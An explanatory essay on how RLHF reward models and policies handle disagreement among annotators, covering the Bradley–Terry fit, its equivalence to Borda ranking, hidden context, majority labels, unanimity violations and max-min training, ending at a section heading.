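# One Reward Model or a Set of Policies: Learning from People Who Disagree in RLHF

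## What do reward models and policies do in RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits goals that people can recognise but nobody can write as a formula, such as a helpful answer in a decent tone. Developers collect many judgements, fit a model that predicts them, and then train the system to produce outputs that the model scores highly.

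Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook revised as late as November 2026, traces the modern form of RLHF to 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained software agents on Atari games by having people choose between clips of play. AI companies began applying the method to language models in 2019. OpenAI established a three-stage recipe with InstructGPT in 2022 and then followed it for ChatGPT. RLHF is now one stage in a longer process that developers call post-training. For mathematics and code, much of that process relies on automatic checks of whether an answer is right. RLHF mainly shapes style, tone and other qualities that have no answer key and on which sensible people can want different things.

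### From a prompt to a preference

Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow and asks for help. RLHF starts from a language model that developers have already trained to answer questions rather than just continue a text. The model assigns a probability to every possible response to the prompt, and each run draws one response according to those probabilities. This makes the model a policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. In most reinforcement learning, each action changes the situation, as when a thermostat switches on the heater and the room warms. RLHF for language models usually simplifies this by treating the prompt as the situation and the whole response as one action, after which the episode ends.

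Suppose two draws produce different responses. The blunt one tells the user that they will be fine and should practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one acknowledges that this sounds stressful, then suggests a single run-through and a rest. An annotator, a person whose judgements serve as training data, reads both and picks one. On some interfaces, the annotator also rates how strong the preference is on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers commonly discard the rating and keep only which response the annotator chose. Comparisons are popular because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

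To train InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used 33,000 prompts for the comparison stage (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), researchers guided the contractors with written instructions, direct feedback and informal conversations, so the data partly reflected the researchers' own view of a good answer.

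### From choices to scores

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. In practice it is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a score. Nobody tells it what the right scores are, since annotators supply only choices. To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. It says that the chance of preferring response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

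$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the reward. If the two rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. If the warm response scores 1 higher than the blunt one, the formula gives $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The chance depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing, and a reward of 4 has no meaning by itself.

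Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward function that makes the annotators' actual choices most probable. If 100 annotators each judge the presentation pair once and 73 choose the warm response, a gap of 0 fits poorly because it predicts an even split. A gap of 2 makes the 73 choices more probable but the other 27 much less probable. Developers usually measure the fit with the logistic loss, the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of each recorded choice. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 for each choice of the warm response and 1.31 for each choice of the blunt one, for an average of 0.58. The average is 0.69 with a gap of 0 and 0.67 with a gap of 2. A gap of about 1 gives the lowest average loss because it predicts the observed 73%.

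A real reward model uses one set of parameters for tens of thousands of prompts rather than setting a separate gap for each pair, which lets it score responses that no annotator saw. The fit still produces a point estimate, a single reward function that best matches the pooled choices. The 27 dissenting choices only make the gap somewhat smaller, and the reward function contains no information about who made them or whether the same people dissented on other prompts.

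### From scores to a policy

In the last stage the policy generates responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers do not let this run freely. The reward model only approximates what people want, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, warns that unrestrained optimisation can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit its errors. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

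$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy $\pi$ produces. The second measures how far $\pi$ has moved from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over responses drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies coincide, and it grows as the new one favours responses that the old one made unlikely. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drift. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to home, and a small one lets it chase reward. (Some authors write the penalty with $1/\beta$ instead, so that a larger value means a stronger push.)

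This problem has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Fix a prompt and treat the probability of each response as a quantity to adjust, under the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another brings no gain, so the derivative of the objective is the same for every response. That condition makes $\log \pi(y)$ equal to $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + r(x,y)/\beta$, plus a constant. Undoing the logarithm gives

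$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities sum to one. In other words, the best policy is the starting model with each response weighted up according to its reward. For two responses whose rewards differ by 1, training multiplies the odds between them by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the starting model gave the warm and the blunt response equal probability, and if these were the only two possible, the result would be:

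| Price of drift ($\beta$) | Odds multiplied by | Share of warm responses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

The reward gap is the same in every row. At $\beta = 1$ the policy happens to reproduce the annotators' 73 to 27 split. At $\beta = 0.1$ it almost never gives the blunt response, although more than a quarter of the annotators chose it. In the limit as $\beta$ approaches 0, the policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response the starting model could give.

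The table describes the exact optimum, so even a perfect training algorithm would produce this concentration. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the general point that under common settings, such as weak regularisation, the objective specifies a concentrated target. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a small gap in reward can move a great deal of probability when training pushes strongly towards high reward, so a modest mistake in combining people's judgements at the previous stage can become a large one in the policy.

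Many developers now use methods that skip part of this pipeline. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), appeared in 2023 and trains the policy on the chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO solves the same optimisation problem, so the difficulty described below also applies to it.

### Noise or disagreement

The Bradley–Terry formula uses the same reward function $r$ for every annotator. As Halpern and colleagues point out, this treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth.

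Two explanations fit the 73 choices out of 100 equally well. All 100 annotators may mildly prefer warmth, by the same reward gap of 1, with each having a 27% chance of choosing the blunt response anyway. Or 73 people may always want the warm response and 27 always want the blunt one. Both explanations produce the same data, and therefore the same reward model and the same policy. A policy that always answers warmly is best for everyone if they all share the mild preference, but if the population is divided, it gives the same 27 people the wrong answer every time.

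Agreement rates cannot distinguish noise from division among annotators. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which they called quite high. But both explanations of the presentation prompt predict the same rate of agreement, about 61%, between two randomly chosen annotators. Separating noise from division would require asking the same person repeatedly or following each person across many prompts, and each example in the data used for fitting contains only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

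OpenAI had some better evidence against the idea that InstructGPT had merely absorbed the quirks of a few individuals. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred its outputs at about the same rate as those who had, and reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted those of others well. This is weaker evidence about the wider public, because the new contractors came from the same vendors as the old ones. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that following the average labeller may often be undesirable, for instance when a text mostly affects a minority group, and said it was studying the disagreements. Lambert still lists whether to treat annotator disagreement as noise or signal among the field's open questions.

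### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, named the general problem "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a preference label but is not an input to the reward model. They write the true reward as $u(a, z)$, where $a$ is the response and $z$ is the hidden context. The annotator's choice depends on both, but the reward model receives only $a$, so it can only fit an average over everyone's $z$.

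*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that hands people objects. Which side people want the object on depends on which hand they use. Suppose that nine in ten annotators are right-handed and that no one recorded handedness. The labels then look like a 90% preference for the right side with 10% noise. The fitted reward gap is about 2.2, and a policy trained hard on it always offers the object on the right. Left-handed people always get the worse side, even though no annotator was confused or careless. If the dataset had included handedness, the labels would not have conflicted.

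With only two options, the pooled fit ranks the majority's choice higher. With more than two, its top response may be nobody's favourite, because it ranks responses by Borda score, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues say that the most likely reward function is often not optimal for any single person.

Siththaranjan and colleagues count as hidden context not only the annotator's identity but also the day of the week, if it affects people's choices, and the instructions annotators were given. For example, one public dataset from Anthropic mixes comparisons made for helpfulness with others made for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on the mixture gets no information about which standard applied. It is therefore safer to think of a group as Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues define it, as annotators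 who rank the compared outputs in the same way, than as a demographic category. The members may have nothing else in common, and nobody needs to know who they are.

### One policy or several

A developer can respond to disagreement in two broad ways. The first is to keep one reward function and one policy, and settle the disagreement during training. Every user then gets the same policy, which has the advantage of needing no information about who is asking. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) grant that aggregation can be useful when a system must choose one action, but they distinguish a broadly acceptable response from a representation of what people prefer.

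Alternatively, the developer can learn several policies from the same data and leave the choice among them until test time, when there is an actual user. Formally, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues want the set to contain, for each group $z$, a policy that is optimal under that group's reward function $r_z$. The robot would need one policy for left-handed people and one for right-handed people, and watching a person take a cup or two might be enough to choose between them. The panicking speaker might get the warm or the blunt answer depending on how they had reacted to a few earlier answers. The approach only helps if the choice is correct, so a left-handed person whom the robot takes for right-handed is no better off than before.

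## What does a single reward model learn from people who disagree?

A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda score, which comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in eighteenth-century France. Each voter ranks the candidates, a candidate gets one point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks lower, and the highest total wins. The logistic loss produces the same order as Borda's rule, although developers usually think of reward modelling as estimation rather than voting.

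### From the loss to the Borda score

The proof needs an idealised setting. Take one prompt with a fixed list of responses, and let annotators compare every pair equally often, without limit. Let each response have whatever score fits best, with no neural network tying the scores together. Write $P(y \succ z)$ for the share of annotators who prefer response $y$ to response $z$, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ for the logistic curve. The loss is then

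$$L(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

At the minimum, a small change in any one score makes no difference to the loss. Differentiating with respect to $r(y)$ and setting the result to zero gives

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) \;=\; \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

The right-hand side is the number of comparisons we would expect $y$ to win if it were compared with each rival once. Dividing it by the number of rivals gives the Borda score. The left-hand side is the number of wins the fitted scores predict. So the best fit gets each response's total wins exactly right, although it may get individual pairs wrong.

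Adding a comparison of $y$ with itself to the left-hand side contributes $\sigma(0) = 1/2$ for every response, so it does not change how the responses are ordered. The left-hand side becomes $f(r(y))$, where $f(t) = \sum_z \sigma(t - r(z))$ is the same strictly increasing function for every response. A response therefore has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it has more expected wins.

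Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments, and Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the result to RLHF with hidden context. They also handle the case where a response wins all its comparisons. No finite score then satisfies the equation, because the logistic curve never reaches 1. A small penalty on large scores solves this by adding a multiple of $r(y)$ to the left-hand side. The left-hand side still rises with the score, so the order of the responses stays the same.

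*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same rule applies to DPO, which trains without a separate reward model. With enough data, the higher a response's Borda count, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the starting model.

### Two groups and four responses

In the example of the panicking speaker, there are four possible replies. A is purely warm, B is a blunt list of tasks, C is a kind sentence followed by a short list, and D is a stock message wishing them luck. From best to worst, Group 1 ranks them A, C, D, B, and Group 2 ranks them B, C, D, A. The groups are the same size, and annotators compare all six pairs without error.

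Everyone prefers C to D, but the groups split 50 to 50 on every other pair. A and B therefore each have an expected total of 1.5 wins, half a win against each of the other three options. C gets half a win against A, half against B and a full win against D, for a total of 2. D gets 1.

To find the rewards, set A and B to 0. By symmetry C then has some reward $x$ and D has $-x$. C's predicted wins must add up to 2, so

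$$2\,\sigma(x) + \sigma(2x) = 2$$

which gives $x \approx 0.53$. The table shows the rewards and what they do to a policy whose starting model gave the four replies equal probability.

| Reply | Expected wins | Fitted reward | Share of replies at $\beta = 1$ | Share at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, mixed | 2 | 0.53 | 40% | 99% |
| A, warm | 1.5 | 0 | 23% | 0.5% |
| B, blunt | 1.5 | 0 | 23% | 0.5% |
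| D, stock | 1 | −0.53 | 14% | under 0.01% |

A policy trained hard on this reward almost always gives C, which is nobody's favourite.

The fitted model is also wrong about every comparison that involves C. It predicts that 63% of annotators prefer C to A, when half do, and that 74% prefer C to D, when everybody does. The fit only has to match C's total, where these errors cancel. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited amount. Adding Bradley–Terry noise to each annotator's choices would not help either, because Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models with different rewards cannot in general be written as one Bradley–Terry model.

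C's success is not obviously a fault. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring responses that no group strongly objects to over polarising ones. Critics say the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones, and C fits both descriptions.

The protection for the smaller group has a limit. If group 1 makes up a share $p$ of the annotators, A's expected number of wins is $3p$, since group 1 prefers it to everything else. C's expected number stays at 2, because as $p$ grows, its extra wins against B offset its losses against A. A overtakes C once $3p$ exceeds 2, which happens when group 1's share passes two-thirds. Above that share, a policy trained hard on the reward gives everyone A, the worst of the four for group 2.

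### What majority labels change

Halpern and colleagues report that the developers of many prominent deployments have several people judge each pair and keep only the majority's choice. The Borda proof still applies, but $P(y \succ z)$ is now 1 if most annotators prefer $y$ and 0 if most prefer $z$. A response's expected wins are then the number of rivals it beats by majority vote, and ranking by that number is the Copeland rule.

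In the example the change matters as soon as one group is larger.

| Group 1's share | Expected wins of A | Expected wins of C | Top reply, all labels | Top reply, majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 2 | C | C |
| 60% | 1.8 | 2 | C | A |
| 70% | 2.1 | 2 | A | A |

With majority labels, group 1 needs only 51% of the annotators to get its favourite reply. Group 2 then gets its worst reply even at 49% of the population, whereas the full labels would have protected it until its share fell to a third. Taking the majority vote cleans the data if the minority labels are mistakes, but if they are sincere, it removes the only information that kept the majority from getting its favourite.

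Majority labels have the advantage that if a majority prefers one response to each of the others, the Copeland rule always ranks it first, whereas Borda may not. But majority preferences can form a cycle, in which most people prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A. Copeland scores may then tie, and some theorists prefer to randomise among the responses with rules such as maximal lotteries.

### Why the other responses matter

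C leads only because the comparisons include D, the stock message, which no one much likes. Everyone prefers C to D, but only half prefer A to D. Without D, A, B and C would each expect exactly one win and the fitted reward would be the same for all three, even though nobody's opinion of them would have changed.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose the model that generates the candidates also produces two clumsy paraphrases of A, making six replies in total, and everyone ranks the paraphrases just below A. A beats both of them every time, which brings its expected wins to 3.5. C wins only half its comparisons with them, as it does with A, so its expected wins are 3. A, the warm reply, now ranks first because the sample included more bad versions of it.

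This is a practical concern because language models often produce near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia and co-workers, which weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it, so that responses with many near-duplicates count for less. The fix needs a measure of how similar two texts are, and the learned rewards depend on which measure is chosen. Shirali and colleagues make the same complaint about DPO, whose solution depends on how developers sample the alternative responses, even with infinite data.

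Annotators could exploit this too. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda voting gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If group 1 has a 51% share in the four-reply example and everyone is honest, C wins with 2 expected wins to A's 1.53. If group 1 instead claims to prefer the stock message (D) to the mixed reply (C), C falls to 1.49, D rises to 1.51, and group 1's favourite, A, wins. Paid contractors who never see the trained system have little motive to do this, but users who rate a product they rely on might.

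### The strength of a preference

Whether C is a good outcome depends on how much people like it. If each person gets a satisfaction of 1 from their favourite reply, $c$ from C, 0.2 from D and 0 from their worst reply, any value of $c$ between 0.2 and 1 fits the rankings.

Suppose $c$ is 0.6. A policy that always gives C provides everyone with 0.6. Tossing a coin between A and B would give each person their favourite half the time and their least favourite the other half, for an average of 0.5, so the compromise is better. If $c$ is 0.3, everyone would do better with the coin toss. An annotator who never errs reports only the order of their preferences, so the labels are the same in both cases, and so are the expected wins, the fitted reward and the policy. More comparisons of this type could never show whether $c$ is 0.6 or 0.3.

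Siththaranjan and colleagues use an example with two responses to prove that no method can always rank responses by average utility from comparisons alone. Everyone gets a utility of 0 from the first response. In one population, half the people get 3 from the second response and half get −1, so its average is 1. In another population, half get 1 and half get −3, so its average is −1. Both populations split 50 to 50 over which response they prefer, so any method that uses only the comparisons must return the same ranking for both, and that ranking will be wrong for at least one of them.

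Real annotators' choices are noisy, and the noise might reveal how strong their preferences are, because people who barely prefer a response choose it less consistently. If all annotators followed the Bradley–Terry formula with the satisfactions above as rewards, about 60% would choose C over D when $c$ is 0.6 and 52% when $c$ is 0.3, so the choice rates would distinguish the two cases.

A single reward model cannot, in general, learn a population's average reward from comparisons. For example, if two-thirds of a population prefer one response by a reward gap of 1, each of them chooses it 73% of the time. If the remaining third prefer the other response by a gap of 3.23, each of them chooses the first only 4% of the time. Overall, the first response wins 50% of comparisons, exactly as it would if everyone were indifferent. But its average advantage is −0.41 in the divided population and 0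 in the indifferent one. Halpern and colleagues explain that the curve in the choice model compresses large gaps more than small ones, so averaging choices is different from averaging rewards. Comparisons would reveal the average only if the chance of choosing a response rose linearly with the reward gap. In voting theory, the possible loss of average welfare is called distortion.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a formula showing that the fit uses rank in place of strength of preference. A response's Borda score equals its average percentile across the annotators' individual rankings, so a reply that someone finds vital counts the same as one they only slightly prefer to the rest, since both rank first. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to university, trained on feedback from mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an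 American aid programme for low-income students. The pooled fit gives this information a low score, even though it only slightly annoys the majority and may decide whether a poorer student can afford to go.

The fit can fail to rank first the response with the highest average utility, even when most people prefer that response. In another of their examples, one response gives 60% of people a utility of 10 and the rest 0. A second, safer response gives 90% of people 3 and the rest 1. A third gives everyone 2. The first has the highest average, 6 against 2.8 and 2, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But when each person compares every pair, the first response wins an average of 1.2 of its two comparisons, while the second wins 1.3, mainly because 90% of people prefer it to the third. The fit therefore ranks the second response first.

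Even with these examples, average satisfaction is not obviously the correct target. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a rule that counts only ranks limits that danger. They also find that Borda and the average give the same order, under mild conditions, when hidden context adds random variation to each response's utility, independently and with the same distribution for every response. This describes careless annotators fairly well, but it is a poor description of two groups with opposite tastes, because there the variation depends on the content of the reply. Shirali and colleagues conclude that learning the average requires some information about the annotators, such as which labels came from the same person.

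### Is the result really best for no one?

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues claim that the most likely reward function often isn't optimal for any single person, but they don't prove this or count how often it happens. Whether the claim is true depends on what "optimal" refers to.

If the claim is about the reward function as a full list of scores, it is almost always true. In the four-reply example, the fitted reward rates A and B equally, though no annotator does. But this rarely matters, because users see only what the policy writes, and a reward function that matches nobody's scores can still produce exactly the reply that somebody wants.

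The claim holds for the policy's choice on a single prompt only under particular conditions. It is false when there are two responses, because only the minority loses, as with the robot that always offers objects on the right. It is also false if everyone has the same favourite, however much they disagree about the rest, because that response wins all its comparisons.

The remaining case is a prompt with at least three responses, where the groups have different favourites and some other response ranks high with most of them. The size of the largest group also matters. With $n$ responses, one that is nobody's favourite loses at least one of its $n-1$ comparisons in every annotator's ranking, so its Borda score is at most $(n-2)/(n-1)$. A response that a share $p$ of annotators put first has a score of at least $p$. A compromise can therefore win only if no favourite has a share above $(n-2)/(n-1)$.

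That limit is one half with three responses, the two-thirds found earlier with four, and 89% with ten. So with ten responses, one that 85% of annotators like best can in principle lose to one that everybody ranks second, if the other 15% rank the favourite last. Language models can produce any number of responses to a prompt, so a large majority does not guarantee that anyone gets their favourite. But the extreme cases need both groups to share a second choice, and there may be no such response, because on some questions every middle position annoys both sides.

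The claim also holds more easily because a policy answers more than one prompt. For example, suppose three groups of equal size compare two responses on each of three prompts, and a different group disagrees with the other two each time. The pooled reward scores the majority's choice higher on every prompt, so each group gets its preferred response on only two of the three. No group gets the policy it would have chosen, even though no prompt had a compromise response. This cannot happen with only two groups and two responses per prompt, because the larger group then gets its preferred response on every prompt.

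So what the claim describes can happen, and the conditions for it are not unusual. How often those conditions hold is an empirical question.

### When the score overrules everyone

The Borda order can give odd results, but it never contradicts a unanimous preference. If every annotator prefers $y$ to $z$, then anyone who ranks $z$ above some third response must also rank $y$ above it. So $y$ beats each of the other responses at least as often as $z$ does, and it always beats $z$. A reward model whose scores are unconstrained therefore also ranks $y$ above $z$.

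A real reward model can't set each response's score independently, because all the scores come from one function with shared parameters. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest such function, in which a response's reward is a weighted sum of a fixed list of numerical features. This corresponds to freezing a language model's internal representation and training only the final layer. They prove that such a model can rank two responses in the opposite order from every annotator. The result holds for the logistic loss and most other convex losses, even if each annotator also ranks responses by a weighted sum of the same features.

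Their construction is easier to follow with named features. Let the features be length and courtesy, measured from some baseline, and start with three replies:

| Reply | Length | Courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 |
| Short | 0 | 0 |

Two of three annotators rank the three responses long, medium, short, and the third ranks them in the opposite order. The best-fitting rewards are evenly spaced, with a gap of about 0.47 between neighbours. The long and medium responses differ only by one unit of length, so a unit of length adds about 0.47 to the reward. The medium and short responses differ by one unit of length and one unit of courtesy, but their gap is also about 0.47, so courtesy adds nothing.

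Now suppose there is a second version of the short reply that is very slightly shorter and more courteous by half that amount. If the first two annotators care four times as much about courtesy as about length, they prefer the new version for its courtesy. The third annotator cares only about brevity and prefers it too. But the reward model rewards length and ignores courtesy, so it gives the new version a lower score. Ge and colleagues also add a near-copy of each of the other replies, which keeps the balance of comparisons the same. If the copies are close enough to the originals, the fitted reward model hardly changes and still ranks the two versions of the short reply in the wrong order.

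(The published proof gives the majority equal weights on the two features, with which they would actually prefer the original. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the proof contains an incorrect parameter value and that correcting it establishes the result. A heavier weight on courtesy, as here, is enough.)

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) attributes the failure to a limit on the size of the model's weights. Where annotators disagree, a larger reward gap lowers the loss on some labels and raises it on others, which limits how large the weights can grow. Within that limit, the model reduces the loss most by fitting common comparisons and pairs with very different features. The two versions of the short reply are nearly identical, so ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing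 to the loss, and their unanimous label has almost no influence on the fit.

A more flexible reward function can still violate unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks with one hidden layer, a fixed width and bounded parameters. They can restore unanimity for linear rewards, under further assumptions, if the compared pairs differ in every direction equally often and by the same amount. Even then, the reward can contradict a consistent majority. Ge and colleagues instead build the ranking directly. For each position, their rule picks the response with the most majority wins among those that a linear reward can place there without overruling a unanimous judgement. Fitting a loss to majority labels respects a majority ranking whenever a linear reward can express one, but it can't guarantee unanimity, because no linear rule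 that uses only majorities can.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by fitting a linear Bradley–Terry reward to rankings from the Habermas Machine project, in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. On samples of 500 topics, the reward reversed 2.24% of the pairs on which all five people agreed and 22.71% of the pairs on which only a majority agreed. Their own method, which penalises reversals directly, reduced these rates to 0.44% and 1.72% with the same features, so most of the errors cannot be due to the features. These rates describe the rankings that the methods were fitted to and do not show how either method would do on new topics.

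The unanimity result points to a possible problem in the large reward models that companies use, but it doesn't show that they have it. Halpern and colleagues call the linear model an analytically convenient special case, since developers often train the features together with the final layer. Even a linear model seems to contradict a unanimous panel only rarely. The reversed majorities are a more serious concern because they occur in more than one in five contested pairs.

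### Uncertainty is not variety

Bayesian methods keep many possible reward functions because a single estimate doesn't show how confident one should be in it. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced a fast version called Bayesian reward extrapolation, or B-REx. It first learns a compact description of the situations in a task. It then uses preferences between demonstrations to infer the posterior, the distribution that gives how probable each possible reward function is given the data. On Atari games, B-REx drew 100,000 reward functions from the posterior in five minutes on a laptop.

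These samples are useful for safety. A developer can be fairly confident that a policy is good if it scores well under nearly all of them, but a policy that scores well under some and terribly under others may be exploiting an error in the reward. Brown and colleagues use the samples to compute high-confidence bounds on a policy's performance and to detect such policies.

The 100,000 reward functions differ because the data leave doubt about a single reward function, not because they represent a diverse population. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), an earlier paper on the method, describes the posterior as being over "the demonstrator's reward function", in the singular. As Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues point out, B-REx also assumes that people choose with Bradley–Terry noise, so it treats disagreement the way the ordinary fit does.

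The difference shows up as data accumulate. In the example of warm and blunt replies, 73% of annotators always want warmth and 27% never do. With 100 labels and no strong prior belief, the posterior puts the reward gap at about 1, give or take 0.23. With 10,000 labels, the margin shrinks to 0.02, but the population is as divided as before. Neither group's preference appears in the posterior, because a group that always chooses the same way would need a very large gap, positive for one group and negative for the other.

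Siththaranjan and colleagues make the same distinction about their own method, distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of scores instead of one. The range is meant to reflect hidden context, and it need not shrink to a point even with infinite data. A posterior like that of B-REx does shrink when the data determine the reward. In the example with four replies, a developer with plenty of labels could draw ten reward functions from such a posterior, train a policy on each, and find that all ten policies prefer the mixed reply.

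## Can one policy be trained to serve divided users fairly?

A developer can keep a single policy without training it on the pooled reward. Several research teams have changed the training target instead, for instance to the reward of whichever group is doing worst. The four replies to the panicking speaker are a useful test of these proposals. Each group values its favourite reply, warm (A) or blunt (B), at 1 and the other group's favourite at 0. Both groups value the mixed reply (C) at $c$ and the stock message (D) at 0.2.

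### Raising the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, begin with what they call an impossibility result. Take a group $u$ and two policies: the one that ordinary RLHF trains on the pooled reward, and the one that would be best for the group's own reward. The alignment gap is how much worse the first policy does by the group's reward, after the drift penalty. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, the theorem puts a floor under this gap:

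$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L D^2}\;\epsilon_u\,(1-\eta_u)$$

Group $u$'s share of the annotators is $\eta_u$, and $\epsilon_u$ measures how distinctive its preferences are. The other symbols are the drift penalty $\beta$ and constants that depend on the features and the training objective. With two groups, $\epsilon_u$ is the total variation distance between their preferences, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any outcome. With more groups, it is group $u$'s distance from some reference group minus the largest distance between that reference group and any other group, so the floor is positive only for a group that stands out from the rest. The floor rises as the group's share falls, so it is highest for small groups with unusual preferences.

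The direction of this result is more convincing than its exact form. A small error in the reward barely hurts a policy, because near an optimum the loss grows with the square of the error. The proof sketch contains that square, but the published lower bound on the loss grows in proportion to $\epsilon_u$, which looks too strong for groups that differ only slightly. The theorem also compares ordinary RLHF with a policy made for one group. If the groups' best policies differ, no shared policy can match all of them, not even the one that Chakraborty and colleagues propose.

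Their proposal is to accept that some group will do worst and make its result as good as possible, which is the egalitarian rule in social choice theory:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r_u(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

At each training step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

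This requires a reward model for each group, and usually nobody has recorded which group each annotator belongs to. Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups by expectation maximisation. Somebody first chooses the number of groups, and the method starts with one reward model for each. It assigns each annotator to the model that makes all of that annotator's choices together most probable, refits each model to the choices of its own annotators, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Suppose one model scores warm replies 1 point higher than blunt ones, another does the reverse, and an annotator chose the warm reply eight times out of ten. Each warm choice is $e$ times as probable under the first model, and each blunt choice is $e$ times as probable under the second. With six more warm choices than blunt ones, the whole record is $e^6$, or about 400, times as probable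 under the first model. A single choice would have given odds of only 2.7 to 1. The method therefore requires a record of which labels came from the same person.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated annotators wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while the max-min policy produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was a fairly easy case because the majority did not care about length and the minority did not care about sentiment, so one review could satisfy both groups.

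A larger test with the language model Tulu2-7B used three pairs of groups with different preferences, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. Expectation maximisation assigned every user to the correct group after four rounds. A single reward model performed poorly when the groups differed in size. On the first pair, its accuracy for the smaller group fell from 70% with an even split to 49% at two to one and 42% at ten to one. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained policy won against the original Tulu2-7B, judged by each group's preferences.

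| Training | Pair 1, groups A and B | Pair 2, groups A and B | Pair 3, groups A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 and 60.0 | 54.5 and 56.0 | 57.8 and 55.6 |
| One reward, even split | 56.0 and 52.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 55.9 and 52.6 |
| One reward, ten to one | 55.1 and 45.1 | 54.0 and 46.0 | 56.0 and 45.0 |

Max-min training beats the ten-to-one model by 10 to 15 points for group B. The middle row is a fairer comparison, because the mixture of reward models was trained on an even split of users. There, the advantage for group B is 8 points on one pair and 2 or 3 on the others, and with only 50 test prompts, 2 or 3 points is about one prompt. Much of the benefit could therefore come from balanced data rather than from max-min training.

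### Comparing one group's reward with another's

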